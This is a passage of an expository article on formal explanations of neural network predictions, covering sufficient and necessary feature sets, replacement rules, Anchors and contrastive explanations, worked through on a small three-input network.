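# Sufficient and Necessary Features in Explanations of Neural Network Decisions

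## What it means for features to be sufficient or necessary for a prediction

A neural network classifier outputs a label without explaining it. One way to explain the label is to identify the parts of the input that determined it. A set of input features is *sufficient* for a prediction if keeping those features at their actual values guarantees the same prediction, whatever values the other features take. Features are *necessary*, roughly, if the prediction would not hold without them. Both notions have a long history in philosophy and logic. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to explain the outputs of machine learning models, have defined them precisely enough for a computer to check.

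An explanation here accounts for the output of a trained classifier, a function with fixed weights that maps every input to one of a finite number of classes. A feature is one unit of the input, such as a pixel, a word, or a column in a table of loan applicants. A *local* explanation concerns a single prediction on a single input, not the classifier's behaviour in general. A *post-hoc* explanation is computed after training and leaves the network unchanged.

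Even a model that people can read may need this analysis. Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, works through a decision tree for tic-tac-toe boards. For one board, the path from the root to the answer tests five squares, but two of them (an x in the bottom-right corner and an x in the top-right) guarantee the answer under all eight settings of the other three. An explanation that lists the whole path therefore includes three squares it doesn't need.

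### A network with three inputs

The definitions are easiest to follow on a network small enough to solve by hand. Let three features $x_1, x_2, x_3$ each range over the interval from 0 to 1, and let the network compute the score

$$s(x) = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1) + x_3 - 0.5$$

It predicts "positive" if the score exceeds 0 and "negative" otherwise. The first term is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), standard in many networks, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Here it is zero unless the sum of $x_1$ and $x_2$ exceeds 1, so the pair works roughly like a logical "and". The third feature adds to the score directly. At the input (1,1,1), the score is 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the prediction is positive.

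### Explanation as abduction

Abduction is reasoning from an observation to something that would explain it, such as from a wet lawn to rain. Formally, it starts with a background theory, a set of hypotheses and an observation. An explanation is a subset of the hypotheses that is consistent with the theory and, together with the theory, *entails* the observation. This means that the observation is true in every situation where the theory and the chosen hypotheses are true.

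Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, fitted neural networks into this scheme. The theory is the network, written out as constraints. The observation is the prediction. The hypotheses are statements of the form "feature $i$ has value $v$", one for each feature of the actual input. For the three-input network that gives:

- theory: $h = \max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, $\;s = h + x_3 - 0.5$, and every $x_i$ lies between 0 and 1
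- hypotheses: $x_1 = 1$, $\;x_2 = 1$, $\;x_3 = 1$
- observation: $s > 0$

This is a slightly unusual kind of abduction. Ordinarily, a hypothesis such as rain is a guess, and the actual cause may be the sprinkler. Here, all the hypotheses are true of the given input, and the only open question is which of them are enough for the prediction. The consistency condition always holds because the input satisfies the theory and every hypothesis at once, so no subset of the hypotheses can contradict the theory.

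The entailment is also a fact only about the network. If "income above 50,000" entails "loan approved", an applicant learns how this classifier behaves, but not whether income makes people repay loans.

### The definition, and three levels of demand

Write $v$ for the actual input, $f$ for the function from inputs to classes, and $\mathbb{F}$ for the domain, the set of all inputs under consideration. A set $S$ of features is sufficient for the prediction $f(v)$ if

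$$\forall x \in \mathbb{F}: \;\Big(\bigwedge_{i \in S} x_i = v_i\Big) \rightarrow f(x) = f(v)$$

A set of features $S$ is sufficient if every input in the domain that agrees with $v$ on $S$ gets the same class as $v$. Marques-Silva calls such a set a weak abductive explanation. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, call the inputs that agree with $v$ on $S$ the admissible completions of $S$, and they usually allow only those within a small distance of $v$. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) instead lets each feature range over a whole interval, as in the three-input network. A set that is sufficient under one choice of allowed completions can fail under another, so that choice is part of the claim.

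The definition covers every completion, so checking a set means finding its worst one. In the three-input network, the score never falls when a feature rises, so the worst completion sets every free feature to 0. There are only eight sets to check.

| Features kept at 1 | Lowest possible score | Sufficient? | Can any feature go? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −0.5 | no | – |
| {1} | −0.5 | no | – |
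| {2} | −0.5 | no | – |
| {3} | 0.5 | yes | no |
| {1,2} | 0.5 | yes | no |
| {1,3} | 0.5 | yes | yes, feature 1 |
| {2,3} | 0.5 | yes | yes, feature 2 |
| {1,2,3} | 1.5 | yes | yes, any one of them |

When $x_3 = 1$, the score is at least 0.5 because the ReLU term is never negative. When $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, the ReLU term equals 1, so the score is at least 0.5 even if $x_3$ contributes nothing. Feature 1 alone is not sufficient, because the input (1,0,0) has $x_1 = 1$ but scores −0.5. Feature 2 alone is not sufficient either, because the input (0,1,0) also scores −0.5.

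Five of the eight sets are sufficient, including the whole input. The whole input is sufficient for any prediction of any classifier, so sufficiency by itself explains very little. The usual remedy is to also require that no feature can be removed without losing sufficiency. A set that meets this requirement is an *abductive explanation*, and the network has exactly two of them at (1,1,1), {3} and {1,2}. A stricter requirement is that no other sufficient set has fewer features. Only {3} meets it, so {3} is the *minimum-size* explanation. The literature calls the two requirements subset-minimal and cardinally-minimal or, more confusingly, "minimal" and "minimum". *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses the second pair of terms, and its example also has a two-feature explanation from which neither feature can be removed and a single feature that is sufficient alone.

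To check that every feature in a sufficient set is needed, it is enough to try removing each feature on its own, as Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022) explain in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*. A set of 20 features therefore requires only 20 checks, although it has over a million proper subsets. This works because adding a feature to a sufficient set only shrinks the collection of completions, so the larger set is sufficient too. If removing one feature makes a set insufficient, removing others as well cannot make it sufficient again. Each check may still require a lot of computation for a large network. No such shortcut exists for checking that a sufficient set is the smallest possible, because the smallest one may share no features with it.

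Refaeli and colleagues treat minimum size as the gold standard, but note that most work on neural networks requires only that no feature can be removed from the set. Ignatiev and colleagues compared the two requirements on small networks, each with one hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons, trained on twelve tabular datasets. On a hepatitis dataset with 19 features, sets meeting the weaker requirement had 11.4 features on average, while the smallest sets had 9.4. On a congressional voting dataset with 16 features, the averages were 4.6 and 3.5. On three of the twelve datasets, the search for the smallest sets did not finish within the 30-minute limit. Ignatiev and colleagues concluded that the extra effort was of questionable value, which seems right as far as length is concerned.

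The explanations {3} and {1,2} differ in content as well as length. They have no feature in common, so a user who sees one learns nothing about the other. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, examined a classifier that predicts a US congressman's party from the same 16 votes. For one Republican, they found 30 explanations, the two shortest of which used nine votes each. A tool that reports only one explanation has selected it from a list like this, which the user generally doesn't see.

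### Necessity, and why it needs more than one definition

The informal reading of necessity, that the prediction would not hold without these features, is harder to make precise. No single feature in the three-input network is necessary in this sense. If only $x_3$ can vary, the prediction stays positive because $x_1$ and $x_2$ together guarantee it. If only $x_1$ or only $x_2$ can vary, $x_3$ guarantees it.

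Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, count a feature as necessary if it occurs in every abductive explanation of the decision, and Huang and colleagues use the same criterion. This definition gives the same result here: the network has no necessary feature at (1,1,1), because {3} and {1,2} don't overlap. There is a necessary feature in an example from Darwiche and Hirth, where a college admits applicants who pass the entrance exam and also have a high grade average, work experience or an earlier application on file. Greg passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience, but his grades are poor. His admission has two explanations, exam plus earlier application and exam plus work experience, so passing the exam is necessary.

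In the three-input network, however, the prediction can flip if $x_1$ and $x_3$ are both free to vary, since (0,1,0) scores −0.5. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) calls minimal groups of this sort necessary reasons, so in that usage the prediction has necessary reasons but no necessary feature. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) adds probabilistic and causal versions, and shows that logical relations between necessity and sufficiency can fail when probabilities are involved. Because "necessary" has several inequivalent meanings, a claim of necessity is hard to interpret unless its author specifies which one is meant.

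### How this differs from an importance score

Most people who have seen an explanation of a neural network have seen attribution scores, which give each feature a number for how much it mattered. Three widely used tools, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, all produce such scores. SHAP approximates the Shapley value, a quantity from game theory that Watson and colleagues describe as the average amount by which adding a feature increases the sufficiency of a random subset of features.

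In the three-input network, all features start at 0 and are switched to 1 in a random order. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in score when it is switched. Feature 3 always adds 1. Feature 1 adds 1 if feature 2 was switched before it and 0 otherwise, so it averages 0.5, as does feature 2 by the same reasoning. The attribution is therefore (0.5, 0.5, 1).

Now replace the first term of the network, so that the score becomes

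$$s'(x) = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2) + x_3 - 0.5$$

(A ReLU can compute this as well, since $\min(1,t) = 1 - \max(0, 1-t)$.) The "and" is now an "or". The score is still 1.5 at (1,1,1) and −0.5 with all features at 0. Feature 1 now adds 1 if it comes *before* feature 2 and nothing otherwise, so the attribution is again (0.5, 0.5, 1). But $x_1 = 1$ is now enough by itself to keep the score at 0.5 or more, and the abductive explanations are {1}, {2} and {3}. The two networks have identical importance scores at the same input but differ on whether feature 1 is sufficient by itself for the prediction, because the averaging removes that information.

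An abductive explanation also omits information that an attribution keeps. It doesn't rank the features or show how far the score is above the threshold. An attribution is more suitable for finding which feature moves the score most.

Some tools do return sets of features but test them by sampling, which gives a weaker guarantee. The best known, Anchors, looks for a set that very probably keeps the label when the other features vary at random. Shih and colleagues point out that an abductive explanation keeps the label with probability 1. Marques-Silva makes the same point more forcefully, citing an explanation for a declined loan application that also matched an approved one. This cannot happen with a logically sufficient set within its domain, because a single approved application that matched the set would show that it was not sufficient.

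### Where the idea comes from

The idea comes from the theory of Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all either true or false. A prime implicant of such a function is a combination of input values that forces the output to be true and has no superfluous part. *A unified logical framework for explanations in classifier systems* (2021) explains that the combination is an "implicant" because it implies the classification and "prime" because no proper part of it does. In 2018, Shih and colleagues used prime implicants to explain single predictions of Bayesian network classifiers, which they first compiled into decision diagrams. They called the result a PI-explanation. Ignatiev and colleagues arrived at the same notion from abduction, and Marques-Silva traces the field to these two independent teams. Ignatiev's method needs no compiled diagram, only a model that can be written as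 constraints and a solver that can answer entailment questions about it, so it could be extended to neural networks. In 2020, Darwiche and Hirth renamed PI-explanations "sufficient reasons" to distinguish them from the necessary and complete reasons they also defined. "PI-explanation", "abductive explanation" and "sufficient reason" are all still used for the same thing.

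## Deciding what may happen to the features left out

The table of eight sets in the previous section allows each feature outside the kept set to take any value from 0 to 1. Some choice like this is necessary because a network with three inputs can't run on $x_1$ alone. Testing the set {1} also requires values for $x_2$ and $x_3$. The *replacement rule* determines which values to use, so sufficiency is defined only once that rule is fixed.

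### Three kinds of sufficiency

*Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) sorts the rules in use for the left-out features into three kinds. Here $(v_S; z_{\bar S})$ denotes the input with the actual values $v$ on the kept set $S$ and the values of some other input $z$ on the rest.

The cheapest rule takes all replacements from one fixed input $b$, the baseline. A set is *baseline sufficient* if

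$$f(v_S; b_{\bar S}) = f(v)$$

Checking this takes a single run of the network. The rule makes most sense where some value already represents missing content. The language model BERT was pre-trained on sentences with some words replaced by a placeholder, so the placeholder is a natural baseline for text. Black is a natural baseline for images of handwritten digits, which already have black borders. The drawback is that the result holds only for the replacement $b$.

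Another option is to draw the free features at random from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$. A set is *probabilistically sufficient* if

$$\Pr_{z \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[f(z) = f(v) \;\big|\; z_S = v_S\big] \;\geq\; 1 - \delta$$

Here δ is the share of changed predictions one will tolerate. (*Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) instead uses δ for the required probability, so a strict requirement there means a δ near 1.) The argument for tolerating a few changed predictions is that a guarantee for every completion can require many more features, only to exclude completions that hardly ever occur.

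The strictest rule allows no failures. A set is *robustly sufficient* if

$$\forall z \in B_\varepsilon(v): \; f(v_S; z_{\bar S}) = f(v)$$

where the ball $B_\varepsilon(v)$ contains every input in which no feature differs from its value in $v$ by more than ε. (Other measures of distance are possible.) If $z$ ranges over the whole domain instead, this becomes the definition from the previous section. Bassan and colleagues recommend robust sufficiency for safety-critical systems, where a single counterexample may matter. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) and *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) both use the version with a ball, and pass each check to a verifier, a program that either proves that the prediction holds throughout a region or finds a counterexample.

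Sufficiency over the whole domain implies the other two kinds for any baseline and any distribution within that domain, while sufficiency over a ball implies them only when the replacement values lie inside the ball.

### The three-input network again

For the three-input network at (1,1,1), each kind of rule can produce several explanations. With an all-ones baseline, every completion is the original input, so even the empty set is sufficient. With an all-zeros baseline, the free features take their worst values, and the explanations are {3} and {1,2} as before. With a baseline of 0.5 everywhere, the empty set scores 0, which is not positive, but keeping any one feature at 1 raises the score to 0.5.

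Suppose each free feature is drawn at random as 0 or 1 with equal probability. Keeping only feature 1 preserves the prediction with probability 0.75, because the prediction changes only when $x_2$ and $x_3$ are both 0. Keeping nothing leaves eight equally likely inputs. Five of them are positive, namely the four with $x_3 = 1$ and (1,1,0), so the probability is 5/8 = 0.625. These probabilities also depend on the distribution. If the draws are instead uniform over the interval from 0 to 1, keeping feature 1 preserves the prediction with probability 0.875, because the prediction changes only when $x_2 + x_3$ is at most 0.5.

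In a ball of radius ε, each free feature can fall to 1 − ε. With nothing kept, the lowest score is 1.5 − 3ε for ε up to 0.5, so the prediction cannot change when ε is below 0.5. If only feature 1 or only feature 2 is kept, the lowest score is 1.5 − 2ε, which is positive for ε below 0.75. With {3} or {1,2} kept, the score never drops below 0.5.

| Replacement rule | Sufficient sets with no feature to spare |
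|---|---|
| baseline of all ones | the empty set |
| baseline of 0.5 everywhere | {1}, {2}, {3} |
| baseline of all zeros | {3}, {1,2} |
| binary draws, required probability 0.6 | the empty set |
| binary draws, required probability 0.7 | {1}, {2}, {3} |
| binary draws, required probability 0.95 | {3}, {1,2} |
| ball, ε below 0.5 | the empty set |
| ball, ε from 0.5 to below 0.75 | {1}, {2}, {3} |
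| ball, ε from 0.75 to 1 | {3}, {1,2} |

The network, the input and the prediction are the same in every row.

Leaving the robust definition also has a less obvious drawback. Under that definition, as the previous section noted, adding a feature to a sufficient set cannot make it insufficient, so it is enough to try removing features one at a time. This is not true when the features left out are drawn at random. For example, a classifier that computes "$x_1$ or $x_2$" on binary inputs gives a positive prediction at (1,0). If no features are kept, the prediction stays positive for three of the four possible inputs, a probability of 0.75. If $x_2$ is kept at 0, the prediction stays positive for only half of the possible inputs. At a required probability of 0.7, the empty set is sufficient and the larger set {2} is not. Adding a feature can also make a sufficient set insufficient in baseline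 tests.

### Where random replacements come from

The probability in the definition above depends on how the free features relate to the kept ones. The simplest method is to draw them independently. Bassan and colleagues use uniform draws, which need no model of the data. But independent draws can combine an age of 20 with 30 years of work experience, and the prediction for such an applicant may say little about real ones. Khosravi, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *What to Expect of Classifiers?*, make the general point that a classifier may behave unexpectedly under some substitutions, because training ties it to assumptions about the data. (A later section covers these off-distribution inputs.)

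The alternative is to draw the free features from their distribution *given* the kept values, so that an age of 20 mostly comes with a short work history. Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021) do this in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* by first fitting a probabilistic circuit, a model of the data distribution that allows fast conditional sampling. The quantity of interest is the *same-decision probability*, the chance that the decision stays the same when the free features are drawn this way.

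This probability is hard to compute exactly, so Wang and colleagues search for sets with a high average output instead. Let $T$ be the decision threshold, $U$ an upper bound on the output over all completions, and $EP$ the average output over the draws. For a positive decision, they prove that

$$\text{same-decision probability} \;>\; \frac{EP - T}{U - T}$$

Each completion that changes the decision scores below $T$, and each one that keeps it scores at most $U$, so the average can be high only if enough completions keep the decision. For {1} in the three-input network with binary draws, the average score is 0.5 and the maximum is 1.5, so the bound guarantees that the probability of keeping the decision is above 1/3. The true probability is 0.75, so the bound is valid but loose here.

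Conditional draws also change what an explanation means. Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_3$ are always equal in the data. Given $x_1 = 1$, every draw has $x_3 = 1, so keeping feature 1 always preserves the prediction. The same would hold for a fourth feature that the network ignores, as long as it always equals $x_3$. A set can therefore count as sufficient because its features predict the rest of the input, whether or not the network uses them. Such a set is fine for predicting how the classifier will treat realistic cases, but it is a poor guide to which inputs the computation depends on.

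Wang and colleagues also measured how much smaller the sets can be when the decision is allowed a small chance of changing. On a census dataset with 11 features, the smallest sets that kept the decision with certainty contained 39% of the features on average. Sets of two features (18%) kept it with an average probability of 0.95. These experiments used forests of decision trees, so the figures may not hold for neural networks.

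Another way to avoid artificial inputs is to check only the rows of an existing dataset. Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martinez (2025), in *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations*, replace the domain $\mathbb{F}$ in the original definition with such a dataset. Without access to the model's internals, they can find a sufficient set from which no feature can be dropped, in time proportional to the number of rows times the number of features. The weakness is that a set may count as sufficient only because the dataset lacks a counterexample. In one of their examples, with four binary features, the input (1,1,1,1) belongs to class 1, and a dataset of seven rows makes both {1} and {2,4} sufficient. When the remaining nine rows are added, {1} fails because (1,0,0,1) belongs to class 0. {2,4} remains sufficient, but this is somewhat lucky, since the only row that matched it in the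 seven-row dataset was the input itself. Marques-Silva and colleagues therefore call these explanations optimistic. I expect the problem to be severe for images, because hardly any two share the exact values of even a few dozen informative pixels.

### How a small ball makes an explanation trivial

In the three-input network, any radius below 0.5 makes the empty set sufficient. In general, the empty set is robustly sufficient exactly when no change of size ε or less alters the prediction, that is, when the network is robust at that input. More robust networks therefore have shorter explanations at a given radius, and below some radius the explanations are empty. A verifier can prove an empty explanation correct, but it does not show the user which features mattered. A sensible minimum is a radius at which the empty set is not sufficient.

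A small radius can make the test too easy, while a large one can distort images until they no longer resemble the data. Bassan and colleagues settled on ε = 0.12 as a compromise for images with pixel values from 0 to 1. They also varied the radius on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, training a separate network for each value to output a sufficient set with every prediction. The sets passed the robust test on 99.31% of images at ε = 0.01, 90.43% at 0.12 and 68.05% at 0.5. Their average size at those radii rose from 10.2% of the image to 12.99% and then 31.99%, but it was only 0.91% at 0.05. Since each radius had its own network, these figures reflect both the difficulty of the test and the effects of training.

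The range of the replacement values also matters when they are drawn at random. In another CIFAR-10 experiment, uniform draws within 0.12 of the actual values produced sets covering 9.40% of the image, which passed their own test 87.92% of the time. With uniform draws over the full range of pixel values, the sets grew to 50.75% of the image and passed only 15.95% of the time.

Because texts and graphs can vary in size, another possible rule is to delete the free parts without replacing them. Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, show that an empty explanation can pass this test too. Deleting parts of a graph without cycles never creates a cycle, so if a classifier correctly labels a graph "acyclic", any explanation of that label passes, including the empty one. A rule that instead requires every larger input containing the explanation to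 get the same label can be impossible to satisfy. For example, "great" is a positive review, but "not great" contains it and is negative, so even the whole review is not sufficient. In the SST-2 sentiment dataset, 21% of the texts occur inside a text with the opposite label, partly because the dataset includes phrases from its own sentences. The whole input is therefore always sufficient only when inputs have a fixed size, as in the previous section.

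### Anchors

Anchors, the sampling method from the previous section, tests for probabilistic sufficiency. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, explain a prediction with an if-then rule, such as "if the review contains 'not' and 'bad', the prediction is positive". For tables, a condition can also be a range, such as working more than 45 hours a week, so one rule can apply to many inputs. Two quantities describe a rule $A$:

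$$\text{prec}(A) = \Pr_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\cdot \mid A)}[f(z) = f(v)], \qquad \text{cov}(A) = \Pr_{z \sim \mathcal{D}}[A \text{ holds for } z]$$

Precision is the probability that the prediction stays the same when the rule holds, and coverage is the share of inputs to which the rule applies. A rule is an anchor if its precision is at least a chosen threshold, 0.95 in the paper, and the method looks for the anchor with the highest coverage. In the three-input network with binary draws, {3} and {1,2} both have precision 1, but {3} covers half of all inputs and {1,2} covers a quarter, so the method chooses {3}.

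Anchors treats the model as a black box, so it can only estimate precision from samples. The search starts with the empty rule, which applies to every input, and adds one condition per round. To reduce the number of model runs, it uses a bandit algorithm, which is designed for choosing among options with uncertain rewards. The algorithm samples the candidate that currently looks best and the one that could still prove better, until it can separate them to within a tolerance. The search keeps the ten best rules from each round, because if it kept only one, it could not undo a bad early choice. Among the rules that reach the precision threshold with high confidence, it returns the one with the highest coverage.

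Each type of data needs its own replacement method. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues swap words for similar ones with the same part of speech. For tables, they hold the explanation's conditions fixed and draw the rest of the row together from a validation dataset. For images, they keep some patches and lay another picture over the rest. In one case, parts of a dog were enough for an image classifier to predict "beagle" with over 90% confidence in images where those parts appeared underwater or on a human body. Ribeiro and colleagues call the distribution of such images "quite unrealistic" and warn against using these explanations to compare images.

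Their user study helped make the method popular. They asked 26 students with some training in machine learning to predict a model's output on new inputs, or to answer "I don't know". On the census data, students who had seen one anchor were right in 100% of the cases they answered, compared with 68.3% for those who had seen one LIME explanation. But they answered only 43.1% of the cases, compared with 89.2% with LIME. After a second explanation, anchors no longer had an advantage in precision on this dataset (87.4%, compared with 89.9% for LIME), while on data about reoffending the advantage appeared only then (95.8%, compared with 72.9%). Anchors did much better on both visual question answering tasks. The students also needed less time with anchors, and 21 of the 26 preferred them. The study is from 2018 and used models that are now old. It tested whether people can apply an anchor correctly,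 but not whether the anchor would still hold if the features left out were replaced in a different way.

Wang and colleagues tested whether the precision Anchors measures on its own perturbations holds under conditional draws. They set Anchors to find feature sets with precision 0.95, then measured the same-decision probability of those sets with conditional draws. On the census data, it was 0.98. On images of handwritten 3s and 5s, it averaged only 0.66, while sets of the same size from Wang and colleagues' own search reached 0.86.

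### The same sets under three tests

Bassan and colleagues compared all three kinds of sufficiency on the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST. They trained an ordinary network with two hidden layers and explained its predictions with three post-hoc methods: Anchors, sufficient input subsets (SIS) and a 2017 image technique that they call gradient search. The last three columns show how often the resulting sets kept the prediction.

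| Method | Pixels kept | Robust test | Random draws | Black baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 8.98% | 97.51% | 91.06% | 16.06% |
| SIS | 2.35% | 98.08% | 90.72% | 46.1% |
| Gradient search | 40.36% | 97.56% | 94.11% | 16.72% |

The sets Anchors selects for this network are almost always sufficient under the robust test, but the same sets nearly always fail the baseline test. The network gives an entirely black image one fixed label, so an empty set would pass the baseline test on every image the network gives that label, roughly a tenth of them if the predictions are evenly spread over the ten digits. Anchors and gradient search do only slightly better than an empty set would. SIS does better, perhaps because, as Weinbauer and colleagues note, it checks whether the selected part keeps the prediction on its own.

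The high percentages in the robust column need caution because Bassan and colleagues tested sufficiency with an attack rather than proving it. The attack starts from random values within 0.12 of the original pixels and takes ten steps of 0.01 towards a different prediction. A successful attack proves that a set is not sufficient, but a failed one may have missed a counterexample, so the percentages are upper limits on the share of sets that are robustly sufficient. If a prediction holds for every value in a ball, it also holds for random values from that ball, so no method should score lower on the random test than on the robust one. All three methods did, so either the random draws ranged more widely than the attack, or the attack missed counterexamples.

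The robust scores are also nearly identical, although gradient search keeps 17 times as many pixels as SIS. This suggests that most of these predictions survive changes of up to 0.12 whichever pixels one keeps, so the test is a poor measure of the quality of the sets. A score for the empty set would show whether this is true, but the comparison doesn't include one.

For text, the choice of test can change which method looks better. On IMDB film reviews, Anchors and SIS score almost the same (89.1% and 88.97%) when random words replace those left out of the explanation. When BERT's placeholder replaces them instead, Anchors drops to 39.6% and SIS rises to 97.89%. SIS keeps far more of each review than Anchors (22.57% of the words against 1.12%), but this gives it no advantage on the random-word test.

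## Deciding what necessity should mean

A replacement rule determines whether a set of features is sufficient. Whether the set is necessary depends on both that rule and what must happen when its features are replaced. For example, the class might have to change, or the output might only have to fall back to its average. Four definitions of necessity are in use, and they give different results for the three-input network.

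### A feature that occurs in every explanation

Under the criterion from the first section, a necessary feature $t$ occurs in every abductive explanation. Huang and colleagues write this as follows, with $\mathbb{A}$ for the collection of all abductive explanations of a prediction:

$$t \in \bigcap_{S \in \mathbb{A}} S$$

They call a feature relevant if it occurs in at least one of these explanations. At (1,1,1), all three features of the network are relevant, though none is necessary.

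One can find the necessary features without listing every explanation. Huang and colleagues prove that $t$ is necessary if and only if the set of all other features is not sufficient. If some abductive explanation omits $t$, the other features include that explanation and are therefore sufficient. Conversely, if the other features are sufficient, one can remove features from them until removing any more would make the set insufficient, which leaves an abductive explanation without $t$. A feature is therefore necessary in this sense if changing it alone can change the prediction.

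When every feature is binary, checking whether one is necessary takes one extra run of the network, with that feature flipped, to see whether the class changes. Capdevielle and Cifuentes (2025) therefore show in *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* that necessity is easy to detect in any model with binary features, including neural networks. Detecting relevance is much harder. Huang and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard even for monotonic classifiers, whose output never falls when a feature rises and for which testing a single set of features is easy.

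This definition often yields no necessary features. Huang and colleagues give the example of a classifier that outputs 1 if at least two of three binary features are 1. At (1,1,1), any two of the features form an abductive explanation, so none of the three is necessary, even though the classifier depends on all of them. Capdevielle and Cifuentes call a feature *useful* if there is some input, not necessarily the one under explanation, at which changing that feature alone changes the class. All three features of the running example are useful. At (1,1,0), setting either $x_1$ or $x_2$ to 0 makes the prediction negative, and at (0,0,1), setting $x_3$ to 0 does.

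### A set that can change the prediction

No single feature can change the running example's prediction at (1,1,1), but some pairs can. In general, a set $Y$ can change the prediction if

$$\exists x \in \mathbb{F}: \;\Big(\bigwedge_{i \notin Y} x_i = v_i\Big) \wedge f(x) \neq f(v)$$

*From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) calls $Y$ a weak contrastive explanation if changing only the features in $Y$ can change the decision, and a *contrastive explanation* if no smaller subset of $Y$ can do so. The running example has two contrastive explanations, {1,3} and {2,3}, since (0,1,0) and (1,0,0) both score −0.5. The pair {1,2} is not one, because {3} is sufficient for the decision.

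A contrastive explanation is named for the question it answers, which is why the model did not predict something else. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) use a small decision tree that predicts whether a user will read or skip a text. For a short text by a known author, the tree predicts "reads". The answer to "why not 'skips'?" is the length, because the prediction changes if the text is long and everything else stays the same. With more than two classes, a contrastive explanation only ensures that changing the features can lead to *some* other class. In *Why this and not that?*, Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025) answer questions about one particular alternative by computing causes for both outcomes and comparing them.

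Contrastive and abductive explanations determine each other. A *hitting set* of a collection of sets shares at least one feature with each of them. Ignatiev and colleagues showed that the contrastive explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the abductive ones, and the reverse. They derived this from a result of the 1980s about diagnosing faulty systems, but a direct proof is short:

- Suppose $Y$ shares no feature with some abductive explanation $S$. Varying $Y$ leaves $S$ at its actual values, and $S$ guarantees the prediction, so $Y$ cannot change it.
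- Suppose $Y$ shares a feature with every abductive explanation. Then the features outside $Y$ contain no abductive explanation. Every sufficient set contains one, so the features outside $Y$ are not sufficient, and $Y$ can change the prediction.

The sets of features that can change the prediction are therefore the hitting sets of the abductive explanations, and the minimal ones are the contrastive explanations. Conversely, a set $S$ is sufficient if and only if the features outside it cannot change the prediction. This means those features contain no contrastive explanation, so $S$ must share a feature with every contrastive explanation.

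In the running example, a set that shares a feature with both {3} and {1,2} must contain feature 3 and either feature 1 or feature 2, which gives {1,3} and {2,3}. Conversely, a set that shares a feature with both {1,3} and {2,3} must contain either feature 3 or both of the others, which gives {3} and {1,2}. Greg, the college applicant from the first section, has two explanations, one combining the exam with the earlier application and the other combining the exam with work experience. His contrastive explanations are therefore the exam alone, and the earlier application together with work experience. A feature that is necessary in Huang and colleagues' sense is always a contrastive explanation by itself, as the exam is here.

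This kind of necessity is weak in that only one of the possible changes to $Y$ has to change the class. If 0.5 replaces features 1 and 3, the score is still 0.5 and the prediction stays positive. With that baseline, only replacing all three features changes the prediction. The duality also relies on testing every completion over the same domain, so it can fail for tests that use a single baseline.

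### Returning the output to its average

Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2024), in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, don't require the class to change. They work with a numerical output. Let $f_S(v)$ be its average when the features in $S$ keep their actual values and the rest come from a reference distribution, so $f_\emptyset(v)$ is the average with nothing kept. A set $S$ is ε-necessary if

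$$\big|\,f_{\bar S}(v) - f_\emptyset(v)\,\big| \;\leq\; \varepsilon$$

(They also allow other measures of distance.) In other words, when random values replace $S$, the rest of the input barely moves the output from its overall average.

For the running example's score with binary draws, the overall average is 0.25 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.25. With ε = 0, only the set of all three features is necessary. The overall average is still positive, so a set can be fully necessary in this sense even though replacing it leaves the average score on the same side of the threshold. With ε = 0.25, the pairs {1,3} and {2,3} also qualify, because replacing either pair leaves an average of 0.5. Replacing either with zeros instead of random draws returns the score to exactly its baseline value of −0.5.

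The matching definition of sufficiency requires $f_S(v)$ to be within ε of the original output. {3} does rather badly on that measure because, although it guarantees the class, its average score is 0.75, half the original 1.5. The definition is reasonable if the size of the output matters, as with an estimated risk, but too strict if only the class matters.

Bharti and colleagues also prove a counterpart to the hitting-set result. If $f(v)$ and $f_\emptyset(v)$ are more than 2ε apart, then any ε-necessary set $N$ must share a feature with any set $S$ that stays ε-sufficient whatever features one adds to it. If the two sets shared no feature, the features outside $N$ would include all of $S$, so the average output with those features fixed would be within ε of $f(v)$. Because $N$ is necessary, the same average would also be within ε of $f_\emptyset(v)$, so $f(v)$ and $f_\emptyset(v)$ would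 be at most 2ε apart.

### Pearl's probabilities

The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined necessity and sufficiency for causes in general. Let $x$ be the event that Alice takes an aspirin and $y$ the event that she has no headache, with $x'$ and $y'$ for their opposites. Write $y_x$ for the claim that $y$ would hold if an intervention made $x$ true. Pearl's three quantities are

$$\text{PN} = P(y'_{x'} \mid x, y), \qquad \text{PS} = P(y_x \mid x', y'), \qquad \text{PNS} = P(y_x,\, y'_{x'})$$

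The probability of necessity (PN) concerns an Alice who took the aspirin and has no headache, and is the chance that she would have had one without it. The probability of sufficiency (PS) concerns an Alice who took nothing and has a headache, and is the chance that an aspirin would have prevented it. The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) doesn't depend on what she did. It is the chance that she would have no headache with the aspirin and would have one without it. *Counterfactual Feature Regularization for Expansion-Based Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) writes it as a weighted sum,

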